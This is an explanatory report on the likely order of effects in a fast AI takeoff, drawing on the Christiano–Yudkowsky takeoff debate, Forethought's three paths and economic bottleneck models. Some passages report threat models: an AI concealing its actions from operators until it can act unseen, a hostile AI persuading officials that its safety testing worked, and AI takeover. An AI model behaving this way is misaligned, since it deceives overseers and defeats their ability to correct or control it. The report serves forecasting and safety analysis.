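# Which changes would come first in a fast AI takeoff?

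## What does it mean to ask which effects come first?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of AI systems that happens because AI systems do the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity and pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concludes from preliminary evidence that such an explosion could happen and could squeeze years of AI progress into months or less. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

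People who take the prospect of a fast AI takeoff seriously expect it to bring new medicines, longer lives, enough goods to make everyone rich by today's standards, mass unemployment, new weapons, and large shifts of power between states, companies and citizens. This report asks which of these effects people would experience first.

The question arises only because the speed-up would be uneven. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if every process in society accelerated by the same factor, the same events would happen in the same way, but faster. But abundant AI labour would help mathematics and computer science far more than drug development, where experiments are slow, and it would hardly speed up people. If technology moved ten times faster while people did not, the effect on people would be much like being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

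### The terms

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts months to a few years. The usual explanation for why a takeoff would be fast is an intelligence explosion. There is no agreed speed at which ordinary progress becomes an explosion, and *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes any such threshold as fairly arbitrary. Tom Davidson, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, instead measured takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them.

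Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Authors set different thresholds for both. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call a system AGI once it matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They call it superintelligence only if it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

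In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the word AGI and writes of "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, works for days or weeks on its own, and runs in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. A single AGI as Genewein and colleagues define it might do the work of an average office employee, whereas Amodei's system could staff every research institute in the world. Two forecasts of what happens "within five years" can therefore refer to quite different periods if one author counts from AGI and the other from powerful AI.

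### How AI research could speed itself up

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers today. Once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, a single company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Whether the loop then accelerates or fades depends on how much each increase in effort yields. If doubling research effort more than doubles the performance of AI software, the next round has more than twice the effort behind it, and the next doubling arrives sooner. If performance less than doubles, each gain takes longer than the one before and the loop fades. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for every doubling of cognitive effort, with a range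 from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes values above and below 1, the threshold for acceleration, and they give acceleration from software alone about an even chance. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research. If such a value held and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

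Shortages of computing power for experiments or data for training could slow this feedback loop, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Each turn of the loop also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the generation time and shows that growth cannot run towards infinity, as it does in some popular models, unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model currently takes about three months, manufacturing a new chip design in quantity takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect AI to speed up its own software first, then chip design, and finally chip production, which needs capable robots.

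Chan and colleagues estimate that the productivity gains from automated AI research had not reached the threshold for an explosion by September 2026, but were probably approaching it.

An intelligence explosion would first change AI itself. It would affect people through two further steps, research in other fields and physical production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the first step a "technology explosion", meaning a large, sustained rise in the general rate of technological progress, and rates a century's worth of progress within a decade as more likely than not. The second step, an industrial explosion, would be rapid growth in physical production once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. Most physical goods, including homes, depend on this second step.

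### Where the clock starts

How soon an effect comes depends on where one starts counting. Amodei counts five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI. One could also count from AGI, from superintelligence, or from an earlier point, the first large speed-up of AI research. A usable milestone for that early start is the "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates coding, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project describes in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a later milestone, when AI systems collectively match the research effort of all human researchers.

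These starting points may be years apart. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Someone who measures from the first speed-up could argue that the period is about to begin, while someone who measures from superintelligence would have nothing to measure yet.

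Moving the starting point changes which effects count, but not the order in which they happen. If AI displaces many office workers two years before superintelligence exists, that job loss is a strong candidate for the first effect of AGI but is not an effect of superintelligence. Many effects will be excluded this way if Genewein and colleagues are right that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because AI will have had those abilities for some time by the time superintelligence arrives.

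An effect's date is the date AI gains the necessary capability plus the lag before people feel the effect. A household robot might sell within months of becoming good enough and still come late if AI acquires the necessary dexterity late. Amodei names several factors that lengthen lags, such as slow laboratory experiments and the law.

### When an effect has arrived

The other ambiguity is whether an effect arrives when someone demonstrates it, when people can buy it, or when most people have it. Diffusion, the spread from sale to general use, can take longer than everything before it.

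Take a drug that succeeds in a clinical trial one year after AGI. The regulator approves it two years after the trial, and it is in wide use ten years after the trial. Set it beside two other products, with dates invented for the purpose of illustration:

| Years after AGI (illustration) | Demonstrated | On sale | In general use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Bookkeeping software that needs no supervision | 2 | 2 | 5 |
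| Household robot | 3 | 5 | 9 |

The drug ranks first if effects are ordered by when they are demonstrated, second by when they go on sale, and last by when they come into general use. A newspaper can therefore be right to announce a medical revolution in year one even if a patient still sees no change in year eight.

The choice of starting date adds to the confusion. Suppose superintelligence arrives two and a half years after AGI, and we count only what happens after it arrives. The robot then becomes the first demonstration, the drug becomes the first product to go on sale, and the bookkeeping software becomes the first to reach general use. Each could be called "the first effect of superintelligence", even though the dates in the table are the same. If we instead start counting from a research speed-up one year before AGI, every number rises by one and the ranking doesn't change.

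These stages suit products but fit harms badly, because a harm may need neither approval nor customers. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. Job loss falls in between, because employers have to adopt the technology but the people most affected do not. The best way to compare the timing of a medicine, a layoff and an epidemic is therefore to ask when each affects large numbers of people, whether or not they chose it. Dating one effect from a demonstration and another from general use would not be a like-for-like comparison.

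### The candidates

Forethought, in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), compiled a list of ways in which AI might first become "a big deal". Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and it sorted its candidates under five headings: economic, scientific, epistemic (how people come to know things), power and influence, and roughly existential. In plainer words, with medicine in place of science as a whole, and with life extension and material abundance added from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the candidates look like this:

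| Group | Candidate effects | People would feel them when |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Faster growth; robots in factories and homes; shortage or glut of energy; material abundance, meaning enough physical output to give everyone the living standard of a wealthy person today | Goods and income reach households |
| Medical | Faster medical research and new drugs; life extension, meaning treatment that slows or reverses ageing | Patients receive the treatment |
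| Informational | Much better forecasting; personalised misinformation, or defences against it; new ways for groups to reach decisions | People rely on AI for news, advice and negotiation |
| Political | Mass unemployment and wider inequality; central control of armies; stronger democratic oversight; shifts of power between states, or between companies and states; wide access to dangerous knowledge | Employers, governments or attackers act |
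| Existential | AI systems that may deserve moral consideration; emulation of human brains on computers; takeover by AI whose goals conflict with human interests | For a takeover, a single event could be enough |

The groups overlap. Most people would call mass unemployment an economic effect, but Forethought lists it under power and influence, presumably because workers whom nobody needs lose bargaining power as well as wages. Also, a takeover either happens or does not, but energy shortages and new drugs would come gradually, so one must decide how much change counts.

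Forethought's original list contains two more entries under science: a rapid rise in technological research and development, and the automation of AI research leading to an intelligence explosion. The explosion is therefore one transformation among many on the list, and it may not come first. Forethought sketches three paths, which differ in how much of the world has changed by the time superintelligence arrives. Genewein and colleagues similarly suspect that a series of transformative changes may be a better description than the common picture of a single great step caused by the arrival of AGI.

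### Why the order matters

Early changes alter the conditions in which people face later ones. Forethought says an early transformation could affect who has power, how people think about AI, and what tools are available. If AI first becomes good at forecasting and at helping large groups reach agreement, governments would face mass unemployment or a dangerous new weapon with better advice than any government has today. If mass unemployment comes first, those governments may have lost their voters' trust or been replaced by the time better tools exist.

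The order of dangers and safeguards can matter more than the date of either. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI models with strong biological abilities that arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse. People are then exposed to misuse until the safeguards are in place, whereas the same delay would be harmless if the safeguards came first. Order also matters for help from AI itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against leaving all the hard problems to a superintelligence that shares human aims, as some people hope to do, because some of the problems will come before such a system does. Some of the solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only while nobody knows who will hold it, or at least before one party has a commanding lead.

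The order of changes also affects what people should work on now. Forethought argues that only people alive before the first transformation can prepare for it, while later people can use far more AI labour to prepare for later ones. Earlier changes are also easier to predict. But Forethought concedes that the earliest changes may be small, and that some later changes need long preparation.

Even so, few people have studied the question directly. Forethought thinks that knowing which transformations come early is at least as useful for decisions as knowing when AGI will arrive, but finds that these transformations have had "much less explicit attention". Amodei writes that the key question is "how fast it all happens and in what order". He offers guesses for five areas of human life, but he assumes that everything goes right, so his essay cannot rank the benefits against the dangers. Forethought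 considers both, but says it is more confident that the question is important than it is in its own tentative answers.

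## Would much change before superintelligence exists?

Before superintelligence exists, weaker AI systems might produce most of the effects people expect from AI, one after another over several years. Or daily life might change little until superintelligence exists, and the effects that matter would then come too fast for anyone to notice which came first. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces this dispute to a 2008 debate. The economist Robin Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as farming and industry had, with each invention making the next possible over decades or centuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, disagreed.

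Yudkowsky later had a similar argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose views are closer to his own. Both expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful, but they disagree about what the world will look like just before that happens.

### Christiano's criterion

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. In 2021 he put the normal rate at 3 to 4 percent, at which a doubling takes roughly two decades. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

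"Slow" is a confusing word here because the world could go from ordinary growth to annual doubling in five or six years and still pass the test for a slow takeoff. AI Impacts, a research group, compares the test with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's categories, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would usually be moderate on that scale. Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, thinks people should rely less on "fast" and "slow" because the terms are so unclear.

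The test is based on the claim that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already transform the world. Christiano's argument for this is partly financial. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half that sum for an AI that could merely transform it, because the owner would have collected six months of enormous profits. He also expects usefulness to rise in many small steps, because developers will aim for it all along.

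The obvious counterexample is that humans have affected the planet far more than chimpanzees have, even though their brains are similar. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. Developers, however, do select AI systems for being useful.

### Yudkowsky's reply

The fullest record of the dispute is the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Yudkowsky accepts that every powerful system will have precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology must have even 10 percent of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was a reactor that almost did, and it was useless. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, but grows if the average is 1.001. He gives AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a milder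 case. Its first version foreshadowed the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods, and in 2021 neither had much effect outside research.

On this view, people could look back and find a smooth series of steps even though ordinary life had barely changed. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

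He adds that an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities improved only gradually. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would notice the rest. An AI that is only slightly more capable might be certain it could hide everything, and would then lack that reason. People would see nothing unusual until it acted.

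Christiano thinks such jumps mostly occur where few people have tried hard. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat earlier programs by a wide margin because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had written the best ones. He expects that by the time AI is close to transforming the world, companies will have invested trillions of dollars and the easy leaps will be gone. Yudkowsky answers that inventors often succeed with approaches slightly different from the ones that get the most funding, as the Wright brothers did. So far the leading AI systems have come from the companies that spend the most, as Christiano expected. But Yudkowsky's argument is about the system that finally transforms the world, and evidence from earlier systems can't settle it.

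### Could regulation keep weak AI from mattering?

Yudkowsky's other argument is that regulation would keep AI from changing the economy much before superintelligence exists. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but then need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour would save only 23 hours. He says much the same of aircraft, medical devices and houses. Flawless machine translation would not open borders either, because language is not what keeps them closed. In his example, the company whose AI ends the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved it.

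Christiano answered with a list of things that AI could still improve: factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. Some governments may forbid building these, but he thinks it unlikely that all of them will. Yudkowsky pointed out that every developed country rejects open borders without needing to coordinate.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that regulation holds four fifths of the world economy to 3 percent growth a year. Total output can still double in four years if the remaining fifth grows to five and a half times its size, which takes growth of about 53 percent a year. That is extreme, but it requires no new houses or medicines. Regulation would therefore have to restrain nearly everything to keep growth normal. Falling prices might also limit measured growth. If computing becomes much cheaper as it becomes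 plentiful, a huge increase in the amount of computing adds far less to the measured value of output.

Households might also notice little of the early growth that Christiano predicts. He doubts that steel production would rise during the boom, and thinks it might even fall as manufacturers switch to making computers. World output could then grow faster than ever while homes and cars became no easier to afford.

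Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for the sectors he names, and it also implies which sectors would change first. If AI income jumped anywhere, he would expect it to be in lightly regulated products such as coding tools and AI companions. He said he would be only mildly surprised if ten years passed without AGI but with much better coding tools, self-driving cars in many countries and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions. So both men expect software to change early, but they disagree about how much else would change before superintelligence.

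Restrictions can also make a takeoff more sudden. Christiano thinks an abrupt takeoff is very likely if people one day start using AI to speed up AI research after having refused to, or been unable to, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities.

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to turn their dispute into a bet. Christiano proposed betting that world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe, which he called very likely. Yudkowsky thought growth that fast would be hard to achieve. He wanted to exclude a rebound after a pandemic, but agreed that if AI clearly caused the growth, it would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. One difficulty was that Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended, and they did not settle the terms that night.

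### Smooth progress can reach the statistics late

Besides regulation, AI's small initial share of the economy could keep growth normal until late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that a small part of the economy can grow very quickly for years before overall growth changes noticeably. By the time AI's share is large enough to affect overall growth, AI may be close to transforming everything.

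In a comment on that page, Christiano considers a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output, because the total rises from two units to four over the next year. In the four years before that, AI output grows from about 1 percent of human output to 100 percent, and human output also grows a little. Total output more than doubles over those four years, so the takeoff is slow by his test.

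The result depends on AI output tripling each year. The next table compares this with a tenfold rise each year. In this illustration, human output grows 3 percent a year, and human and AI output are both set to 100 in year 4.

| Year | Human output | AI output, tripling | Growth of total | AI output, tenfold | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 1.2 | | 0.01 | |
| 1 | 92 | 3.7 | 6% | 0.1 | 3% |
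| 2 | 94 | 11 | 11% | 1 | 4% |
| 3 | 97 | 33 | 24% | 10 | 12% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 53% | 100 | 87% |
| 5 | 103 | 300 | 102% | 1,000 | 452% |

With tripling, total output rises from 90 to 200 between year 0 and year 4, and people live through several years of extraordinary growth before the first annual doubling. With a tenfold rise, the first annual doubling begins shortly after year 3, when total output is only about a fifth higher than in year 0. AI improves smoothly in both cases, but in the second almost nobody outside the AI industry would have had time to feel the effects.

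Real economies differ from this model in ways that Christiano thinks would slow takeoff. The main difference is that people and AI may produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, which would make weak AI valuable earlier. One form of this is AI that can do short tasks but still needs people for long ones, and he gives perhaps a 30 percent chance that this alone would make takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter thinks the benefit is small enough to ignore, because the part of a job that AI can't speed up will soon limit how fast the whole job gets done.

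Christiano also suggested watching yearly revenue from general AI systems. If it reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI transforms the economy, he thinks a slow takeoff is very likely. If it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the likelihood of a slow takeoff depends heavily on how one values speculative investment in AI.

### Output and the point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, thinks output is the wrong thing to watch. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he focuses on the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome of the AI transition. AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but each requires different capabilities and follows them after a different lag, so one can easily come years before the other.

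Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the point of no return might come before economic growth speeds up. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to replace many workers, so it must be cheaper than they are. But a single system that advises a political faction could cost a million dollars a day and still be worth it. Companies also have to design products, test them and build factories before growth rises, whereas an AI with hostile aims may only need to persuade officials that its safety testing worked. That could be easy if many respected people already believe it. Governments might also keep their best AI for themselves, and then it would affect the balance of power well before it affected the economy.

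As a historical parallel, he points out that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. Many peoples had passed the point of no return long before then.

A commenter objected that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population had been growing at about 0.14 percent a year, enough to double in 500 years. At that rate, the world's population would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BC and AD 1000, while the usual estimates are nearer to fifty-fold. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported him less than he had thought.

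Kokotajlo's main argument doesn't depend on the example, but it is weaker than a prediction, since he says the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth or years after it. He reports that Christiano was not convinced. Christiano expects AI products to take so little time to develop that companies can deploy them, and raise growth, before much better versions exist.

Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by whether small failures give people a chance to learn before a large one, whether the leading systems differ from each other, whether people are alarmed, whether several projects compete, and how strange the world has become. These are harder to measure than economic output, but all five could change while growth stayed normal. A government that waited for the growth figures would then act too late.

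### Three paths

Forethought turns the dispute into three possible paths, which would look quite different to someone outside the AI companies.

On the first path, a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. Governments, jobs and hospitals look much as they do today until the world suddenly faces superintelligence, which may not be under anyone's control. Yudkowsky expects something close to this. Nearly all the other effects would come after superintelligence, if at all, so their order would hardly matter to people beforehand.

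The second path is a turbocharged economy. AI systems take on longer and harder tasks, and many industries grow faster. Companies lay off many workers, while some owners become extremely rich. Research speeds up but still needs humans. People learn by trial and error how to handle AI agents of roughly human ability before an intelligence explosion begins in earnest. Outsiders would see the effects in wages, layoffs and elections. This path is the closest to Christiano's view.

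Neither man had much to say about the third path, which Forethought calls "epistemics first". On this path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and reach agreements. It works in the background, so people may never notice a revolution, and output need not rise much. But AI would increasingly determine what people see and trust. They might come to understand their situation far better than anyone does today, or their own assistants might mislead them.

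Forethought doubts the silent path for three reasons. Today's AI already seems close to what the other transformations require. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems weaker than AGI should be able to change a lot. New technology can spread slowly, but people sometimes adopt it very quickly once it is good enough, and they can find ways around some obstacles.

The second reason repeats Christiano's argument, so Yudkowsky's reply applies here too, since a technology that develops smoothly can still have sudden effects. The first and third reasons fit this case better because we can check them against existing products. But they show only that other changes could come before superintelligence. Whether those changes do depends on how much time is left, and if AI research speeds up sharply, a technology that needs five years to spread may not have that long.

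### Which side do the years to late 2026 favour?

Christiano's description of the lead-up to superintelligence has held up better than Yudkowsky's. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, with AI revenue and investment growing rapidly long before AGI, and that is roughly what happened. He also expected AI to take over AI research gradually, while Yudkowsky suspected that AI would do all of it only after the world had ended. The share of Anthropic's research that AI does with little supervision has risen steeply, but not all at once.

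But he wrongly expected the chip company Nvidia to lose ground to other companies that profit from AI. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* (2026) thinks Christiano's record is better than Yudkowsky's, though not by a large margin, and recalls that Christiano lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The larger claim, that weak AI would transform the world first, has much less support so far, because world output has not visibly accelerated. This does not prove Yudkowsky right, because his view is compatible with almost any amount of AI business before superintelligence, and growth could be slow in 2026 and still be fast in 2029. But Christiano himself has become less confident. In 2018 he gave a fast takeoff a 30 percent chance, and in his later comment on the arithmetic he gave it 40 to 50 percent, mostly in worlds that would only just fail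 his test. According to the 2026 commenter, who had recently talked to him, he now gives a slow takeoff only a 40 percent chance.

One can go further and argue that if takeoff is beginning now, it is already fast in Christiano's sense. He predicted that incredibly powerful AI would emerge in a world where "crazy stuff is already happening", but most people's work, homes and medical care in 2026 are not very different from 2018. If superintelligence is two or three years away, there isn't enough time left for a four-year doubling of output before it arrives.

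Christiano's test can be met after superintelligence arrives. It requires only that a four-year doubling of output be complete before the first one-year doubling begins, and even a superintelligence might need years to build the factories and robots for a one-year doubling. In a case Kokotajlo describes, an AI costs $10,000 for each hour of its thinking, so it does little for the economy, yet it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. The point of no return passes, output later doubles over four years, and only then does it double in one. This takeoff passes Christiano's test, but the growth comes after people have lost control, so it does not support his claim that weaker AI would transform the world first. For that claim to hold, AI would have to spread through the economy for several more years before superintelligence arrives.

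## What decides how long an effect lags behind the capability?

How fast AI can change a field depends on how much of the work is thinking. In economics, the marginal return to an input such as labour or land is what a little more of it adds, which can be close to nothing when something else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter would help with a given task, and how soon. Once AI makes intelligence abundant, the lag is mostly the time it takes to get whatever else the task needs.

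### Five limits

Amodei lists five things that can hold a project back however much intelligence is available. One is the speed of the outside world. Bacteria grow at the same rate however clever the biologist is, so an experiment that needs a two-week culture takes two weeks. Another is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner.

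Some things are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, such as three stars that orbit each other, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days. Human constraints, such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, also limit a technology's effect. Nuclear power works, but regulation and what Amodei considers misplaced fears have greatly reduced its effect. The last limit is physical law. A computer, for example, needs a certain minimum of energy for every bit it erases.

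Physical law is the most rigid of these limits, but it will rarely decide which effects come first, because technology is often far from reaching it. A commenter on the LessWrong page *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* estimates that a recent Nvidia AI chip uses roughly ten million times the physical minimum energy. Human constraints are the most variable. A parliament can abolish a waiting period in an afternoon, but it can't speed up biological processes such as ageing in mice.

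### The arithmetic

Suppose a project consists of steps that follow one another. Step i takes tᵢ years without AI, and AI makes it sᵢ times faster. The whole project then takes

T = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + … + tₙ/sₙ

years. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

Suppose a project requires seven years of thinking and three years of waiting for cells to grow, parts to arrive or officials to answer. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster and leaves the waiting unchanged, the thinking takes less than four weeks and the whole project takes 3.07 years, which is 3.3 times faster than before. No further increase in intelligence can bring the total below three years unless it also shortens the waiting. Making the thinking 1,000 times faster instead of 100 would save only 23 more days, while cutting the waiting by a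 third would save a year.

The next table applies the formula to three invented projects that would each take ten years without AI.

| Project (illustration) | Years of thinking | Years of waiting | Total if thinking is 10 times faster | Total if thinking is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Device that needs testing | 7 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.07 |
| Power station | 2 | 8 | 8.2 | 8.02 |

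Without AI, all three projects finish at the same time. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, the software is ready after five weeks and the power station after eight years. If AI makes the thinking only 10 times faster, the software takes almost eleven months longer than that, and the power station only about two months longer.

### Steps that have to wait for each other

The formula assumes that each step has to wait for the one before. Steps that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, and together they take only as long as the longest one. For example, three laboratories can finish three one-year experiments in one year, unless each experiment builds on the result of the last, in which case they take three years however many laboratories there are. The minimum time for a project is therefore the length of its longest chain of dependent steps.

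Millions of AI workers help a great deal with parallel work, but their numbers alone can't shorten a chain of steps that must be done in order. Amodei thinks many of the big discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent of each other, so researchers could pursue a large number at once. But each would still need several rounds of experiments, because some things can't be worked out by logic alone.

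This explains why he is open to the idea that AI could produce a thousand years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical that it could produce a hundred years of progress in one. The average pace in the first case is at least as high as in the second, but one year is too short for several rounds of slow experiments.

Running a thousand experiments at once requires a thousand sets of equipment. AI can also shorten the chain by choosing better experiments, so that researchers learn more from each round. Suppose the three years of waiting in the first example consist of six rounds of six months each. If better experiments cut this to three rounds, the project takes 1.57 years instead of 3.07.

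### Changing the method

AI might also replace a slow step with a different one. In one of Amodei's examples, researchers use tests on cells to learn what they now have to learn from live animals. He expects other limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but thinks AI will find ways around more and more of them over time, though never all of them.

Some LessWrong commenters think he underestimates how far this could go. One asks how anyone can be confident that a bottleneck has no way around it when AI could put many times more thought into the problem than civilisation has spent on any topic. Another expects experiments to run at least ten times faster with humanlike robots than with human hands. In the first example, that would cut the waiting from three years to 0.3 years and the whole project to about four and a half months.

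But robots speed up only the handling. They can prepare samples all night, but the cells still grow at their own rate. If half of the three years is handling and half is growth, robots that work ten times faster would cut the total to 1.65 years.

Researchers also have to check a new method before they can rely on it. Checking whether a test on cells predicts what happens to an animal over two years takes two years, unless existing records contain the answer. The first projects therefore mostly have to use the old method, and later ones benefit from the new one. This makes the argument that AI will get around bottlenecks much stronger for the tenth year after a breakthrough in AI than for the first, and the earliest effects will tend to be those that need no new method.

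Part of this disagreement is about how capable AI will become. The commenters object that Amodei seems to assume AI will be only a little smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. He expects AI to keep improving itself, but he thinks this will matter less than one might imagine because the other limits will remain. The arithmetic supports him for any step that AI leaves unchanged, but we can't use it to work out which steps those will be.

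### Weak links

Economists have applied similar reasoning to the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe production as a set of tasks that complement each other, so that more of one does not easily make up for less of another. They call such tasks weak links. In the simplest version, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁, Y₂ and so on:

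Y = [Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task's output can replace another's. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, which makes every task essential. If all tasks but one produced an infinite amount, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

When σ is one half, the formula simplifies to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …, which has the same form as the sum of steps above. If two tasks each produce 10 units, total output is 5. If AI then raises one of them to 1,000 units, total output rises to 9.9, and no further increase in that task can raise it above 10.

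In the full model, people can move from the tasks that machines take over to the tasks that are left. This helps, but people improve slowly at the remaining tasks, and that limits output. Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern in American history. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, but most of the productivity gain came from giving machines more tasks. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

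Jones and Tonetti then use the model to project future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They warn that these are early results and the numbers may change. They used ChatGPT's research tool to measure which tasks businesses had automated, a step they call "heroic".

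Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to this idea of bottlenecks. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly on the grounds that AI will automate tasks earlier than Jones assumes.

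Weak links can also make the eventual change more abrupt. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that when tasks are complements, automating the last ones is worth far more than automating the earlier ones, because it removes the last bottlenecks. Suppose a product takes ten one-year stages, and AI makes each stage it takes over a hundred times faster. Production is about twice as fast once AI has taken over five stages, about nine times as fast with nine, and a hundred times as fast with all ten. The benefits therefore stay modest for a long time and rise steeply at the end, provided AI can eventually do every task.

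Research has weak links too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises economists' work on research steps that are hard to improve and so limit how much AI can speed up the production of ideas. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may slow the benefits of AI and speed up the risks, because an attacker can do great damage by breaking a single link.

The order of effects depends more on what it takes to make each product than on the average across the whole economy. A translated novel needs little besides the text and a reader. Building a house takes land, a permit, materials and a crew, and AI has to speed up nearly all of these before houses are finished much sooner. Translation could therefore change completely with little effect on economic growth.

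### AI as a normal technology

Once a product exists, people still have to start using it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect this to keep AI's effects gradual, with transformation taking decades. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion into general use may then require changes to organisations, social norms and laws. In an example from Narayanan's slides on the paper, language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals who create simple apps with AI are the early adopters.

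Each stage has its own speed limit, and developers often can't improve a product until people have used it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing itself, with self-driving cars, which have taken more than two decades, largely because developers have to test them on real roads. It also quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

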